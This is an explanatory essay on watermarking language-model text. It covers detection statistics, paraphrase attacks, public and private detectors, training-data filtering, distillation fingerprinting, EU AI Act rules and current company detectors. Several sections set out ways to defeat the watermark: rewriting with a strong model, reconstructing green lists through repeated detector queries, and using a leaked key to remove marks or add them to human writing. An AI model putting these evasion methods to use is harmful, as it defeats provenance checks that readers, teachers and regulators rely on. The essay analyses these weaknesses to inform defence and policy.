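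A rough calculation supports the introduction. Suppose that half the tokens in a marked passage are green, compared with a quarter in human text. In a 600-token text with 150 marked tokens, the watermark would add about 37 green tokens to the 150 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 10.6, so the average z-score is 3.5 and the AUC is about 0.99. If a tenth of the text is marked, the same calculation gives an AUC of 0.84 for 600 tokens and 0.72 for 200, very close to the lower figures. The sentence in the results section most likely describes the 10 percent condition by mistake.

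### People who are determined to remove it

None of these experiments shows that the watermark can withstand a determined attacker. The first paper does not try to defend against patient rewriting by hand. It also assumes that any model the attacker can use freely is much weaker than the watermarked one, since an attacker with an equally good model would not need the watermarked one. In the reliability paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that an attacker with the key and a strong paraphrasing model could remove the watermark completely. Later theoretical work proves, under fairly general assumptions, that any strong watermark can be removed.

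They had faced a version of this argument in 2023, when other researchers pointed out that an ideal paraphraser, able to choose freely among all texts with the same meaning, would erase any watermark. They replied that nobody had demonstrated such a paraphraser, and that even GPT-3.5 had failed to remove the watermark of a much weaker model. That reply is weaker now because today's models rewrite text far better than GPT-3.5 did, and the token counts from 2023 may no longer apply. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its own watermark completely, but that replacing every word will. The company adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is fair if a person did the rewriting, but text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated.

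The better reply from Kirchenbauer and his coauthors is still that removing a good watermark takes "active effort". The amount depends on the length of the text and the tools available, and it may be very little for a short post. But when nobody is trying to hide that a text is AI-generated, the watermark only has to survive ordinary editing.

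## Who has reason to use the watermark, and for what?

A watermark that survives ordinary editing is useful only if whoever runs the model has put it in the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede in the reliability paper that this is the drawback of their approach. Retrieval has the same drawback, but post-hoc detectors do not.

The company's incentives are mixed. Many of the people who would benefit, such as teachers and readers, may not be its customers. Some of its customers would rather not have their text traced, and they have a reason to leave if the company marks its output and its rivals don't. Goldstein discussed the political and economic incentives for adoption on TWIML AI's podcast in March 2023. According to Arize's written summary of Kirchenbauer's 2025 talk, providers may still use watermarks for their own "data hygiene", presumably to keep their models' output out of their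 training data, even if they are reluctant to offer a public detector. This is the host's point, and Kirchenbauer doesn't make it in any of the remarks the summary quotes.

### Public and private detectors

Under the scheme in the 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the company can publish the detector, so that a social media platform can test every post itself and a student accused of cheating can repeat the test. Or it can keep the key secret and answer queries through an online service.

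A public detector makes the watermark insecure, because anyone who can work out the green lists can also tell which words to change to remove it, or can add it to a human text to make it look machine-written. The reliability experiments assumed that the editor didn't have the key, so their results apply only to a private detector.

A private detector prevents independent checking, and it isn't perfectly secure. Every answer reveals a little about the lists, so someone with unlimited access might eventually reconstruct them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore advise the company to monitor queries. They also suggest making each list depend on several previous tokens, or choosing at random among several keys, so that an attacker would need far more queries. But in the simplest version of the first method, changing one token disturbs the lists for several later ones, which makes the watermark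 more fragile. With the second, the detector has to try every key, which raises the chance of a false match.

A leaked key would do more lasting damage. Hof (2026) points out in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* that neither a positive nor a negative test result would then mean much. A text without the watermark might have had it removed, and a text with it might be human writing that somebody marked to discredit the author. The company could switch to a new key, but everything it had marked with the old one would remain in doubt.

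### Classrooms and platforms

The first paper listed cheating among the harms. But in their 2024 ethics statement, Kirchenbauer and colleagues say that falsely accusing a student is serious, while even a correct detection brings "only minuscule benefits" to students' learning.

A lower error rate would not fully answer this argument. If catching a student does almost nothing for that student's education, the harm from even rare false accusations may outweigh the detector's benefits. But the statement covers only the benefit to learning. Other students have an interest in fair grades, and some may write their own essays because they fear getting caught. A school that values those benefits could reasonably disagree.

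In the statement, Kirchenbauer and colleagues are more hopeful about social media, where a system for finding fake news and spam could use the watermark as one signal among several. They suggest that a platform could tolerate more errors if its terms of service explained the system's purpose and limits. A mistake there might mislabel a post, which is less serious than an accusation of cheating.

The other signals matter because machine-written posts may be rare. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of human posts. If 1 post in 100 is machine-written, about 45 percent of the flagged posts will be machine-written. If the platform runs the detector only on accounts that behave suspiciously, and half of their posts are machine-written, the figure rises to about 99 percent.

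### Is origin the right thing to check?

Some critics think watermarking is overrated because readers usually want to know whether the named author stands behind a text rather than whether AI wrote it. A digital signature can show this. The author uses a secret key to produce a short code that depends on the exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the author signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. This is more useful than a watermark for a message that seems to come from a bank, because the customer needs to know whether the bank sent it, and it hardly matters whether a chatbot helped with the wording.

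The best reply is that a signature shows only what the signer is willing to vouch for. A student can sign an essay that a chatbot wrote, and someone who runs a bot network can sign its posts with invented names. A developer also can't tell from a signature whether a model wrote a web page. Signatures are also easy to remove. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes signed notes that the company attaches to files made by its model Claude. Re-saving a file or taking a screenshot can remove the note, whereas the watermark stays in text that someone copies and pastes.

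The critics also object that people with enough access to a model's internal workings can bypass its watermark. A company that relied on watermarking would have to restrict such access, which could hold back useful safety research. This is a serious drawback if the company aims to stop every determined user, but if it only wants to identify ordinary chatbot text, it can give some researchers unmarked access without making the watermark much less useful.

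Räz (2024), in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, is more concerned about who runs the test. People normally accept whoever signs a text as its author unless evidence such as an unfamiliar style or an earlier dated version suggests otherwise. Anyone can examine and dispute that evidence, but only the company can run the test for a private watermark. Because that test is decisive, the company gains sweeping power to determine authorship. Räz proposes an institutional remedy but considers it only partial.

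An independent body could hold a copy of the key and repeat disputed tests, although every extra copy makes a leak more likely. The company can also make a weaker claim about what a positive result means. Anthropic says its watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A writer could still respond to a positive result by showing drafts or notes. This helps only if schools and publishers interpret the result as cautiously as the company does.

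Räz also argues that some social groups may be more interested in low-entropy text than others, so detectors would miss more of the machine-written text that matters to those groups. The watermark is weaker in legal documents and code than in most other text, but whether this affects some social groups more than others is an open question. Such unfairness would differ from the kind found in some post-hoc detectors, because missed text leaves readers less protected, while false positives can get people wrongly accused.

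### Filtering training data

A company that trains models can use the watermark to find its models' earlier output in the pages it collects from the web, then remove that text or give it less weight in training. It can do this with its own key, without a public detector and without accusing anyone. Some AI safety researchers see another benefit in this filtering, because they worry that a model trained to predict the text of other AI systems could end up imitating a dangerous one.

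The company can set a much lower threshold than a school could, because losing some human pages matters little in a very large collection. A z-score threshold of 2 would in theory discard about 2.3 percent of human pages. Detection would also need only a quarter as much text as at a threshold of 4, since the amount of text needed grows with the square of the threshold.

Anthropic says that its key can't identify text from another company's model, even if that text is watermarked. If one company's models had written a third of the machine-generated text on the web, its filter would miss the other two-thirds, along with everything its own models wrote before it started watermarking. Companies could run each other's detectors, but each would then be helping its rivals build cleaner datasets.

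Some marked text may get through the filter. If someone trains another model on it, Kirchenbauer said in the talk for Arize, "the watermark is sticky and shows up in the new model's generations." The new model learns which words tend to follow which, and in marked text those words are green more often than in unmarked text. Text written by one company's model can therefore faintly carry another company's watermark, which makes a positive result weaker evidence of which model produced the text.

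### Detecting a copied model

The same trace can show that someone has copied a model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, copying the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026), which Kirchenbauer and Goldstein coauthored, describes a way to detect this.

The teacher's owner gives the suspected student n passages and looks at the token it would write next after each one. If the student's internal parameters are public, the owner can calculate the exact probability that this token is green. Otherwise the owner has the student write one token after each passage and counts the green ones. The average, g, should be close to γ, the green list's share of the vocabulary, if the student's output has nothing to do with the teacher's key. The probability of a surplus at least this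 large arising by chance is no higher than:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose that γ is 0.25 and the student chooses green tokens 27 percent of the time. With 1,000 passages, p is about 0.45, which is no evidence. With 10,000 passages, p is about 0.0003. The owner can keep requesting more text, so a trace too faint to detect in a single essay can become convincing.

The ordinary green list watermark leaves only a diluted trace in the student, so the owner may have to make the teacher's output noticeably worse to get a clear result. Xu and colleagues reduce this cost by favouring the green tokens that a student is most likely to pick up. They don't know what the student looks like, so they use another model, the proxy, to stand in for it. The adjustment to each token's score is proportional to:

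q × (I − L)

q is the proxy's probability for the token, L is the total probability of all green tokens, and I is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. The formula approximates how much training on that token would raise the proxy's probability of generating a green token.

Suppose the proxy gives "overcast" a probability of 50 percent, "grey" 40 percent and "gloomy" 10 percent, and that "overcast" and "gloomy" are green. L is then 0.6. The adjustments are +0.20 for "overcast", +0.04 for "gloomy" and −0.24 for "grey", each multiplied by a strength the owner chooses. The ordinary watermark would have raised both green words by the same amount, pushing the model more towards the unlikely "gloomy".

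Xu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When both methods left the teacher equally accurate, p was 0.09 for the ordinary green list and 0.01 for the new one. The new method also gave a better trade-off in dialogue and code. A p of 0.01 would be weak evidence for accusing a competitor, since up to 1 in 100 models not trained on the teacher's output could produce it. But if the surplus stayed the same, doubling the number of passages would square p, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001.

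This use serves model owners much more than the public. Xu and colleagues say they did the work partly because of claims that companies were distilling competitors' models in violation of the terms of service. An owner can run the test privately, so it has a commercial reason to watermark text even if readers can never check for the watermark. In a related use with wider benefits, the publisher of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, can put watermarked text in it and later check whether a developer trained a model on the benchmark.

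### What EU law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI both present their text watermarks as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The European Commission lists text alongside audio, images and video, and says the marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

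Systems already on the EU market had four more months, until 2 December, to comply. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, attributes this grace period to a later regulation, the Digital Omnibus. Providers that fail to comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

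A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November, 103 of which had signed the section on marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The Act's separate duty to tell readers is narrower. Publishers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out the odd result that a fully AI-written article can appear without a label, while Claude's watermark can flag a text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts. Such flags may be rare, since a text with only its grammar corrected carries hardly any watermark.

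### Who can check text now?

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. In August 2026 the company promised a detection service. By December it was offering one in a private preview, unavailable to the public, to organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output.

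OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, in October. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that textGrain covers text from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in the EU, and that customers who build products on OpenAI's models can opt in anywhere. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and says that researchers get access to detection first.

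OpenAI's test results support that caution. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17 percent. The 1 percent target is more than 300 times the theoretical false positive rate for the green list at a threshold of 4. At these rates, a positive result on a short passage is far too weak to justify accusing a student.

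Google's watermark, SynthID, covers text as well as images, video and audio. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) notes that Google seems to have been marking Gemini's output before Anthropic's announcement. In October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone detector that is open to everyone and recognises marks from several companies, including OpenAI. But *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists only photos, video and audio as things it can check. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector also bars bulk queries. Kirchenbauer and his coauthors recommended this kind of precaution for private detectors.

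Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. A university with access to Anthropic's detector can test a student's essay, but the student may have no way to repeat the test.

Opening every detector to the public would still leave readers with too many to try. Hof imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, each with its own key. The developer that released the model can't ensure they all switch the watermark on, and a reader who finds a suspicious text would have to ask a hundred separate services. The Code of Practice suggests sending each query to the relevant providers, adding a readable pointer to the right detector, or building a shared service. A shared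 service would need much stricter thresholds than the one in OpenAI's test. If a hundred independent detectors each wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts, about 63 percent of human texts would be flagged by at least one detector.
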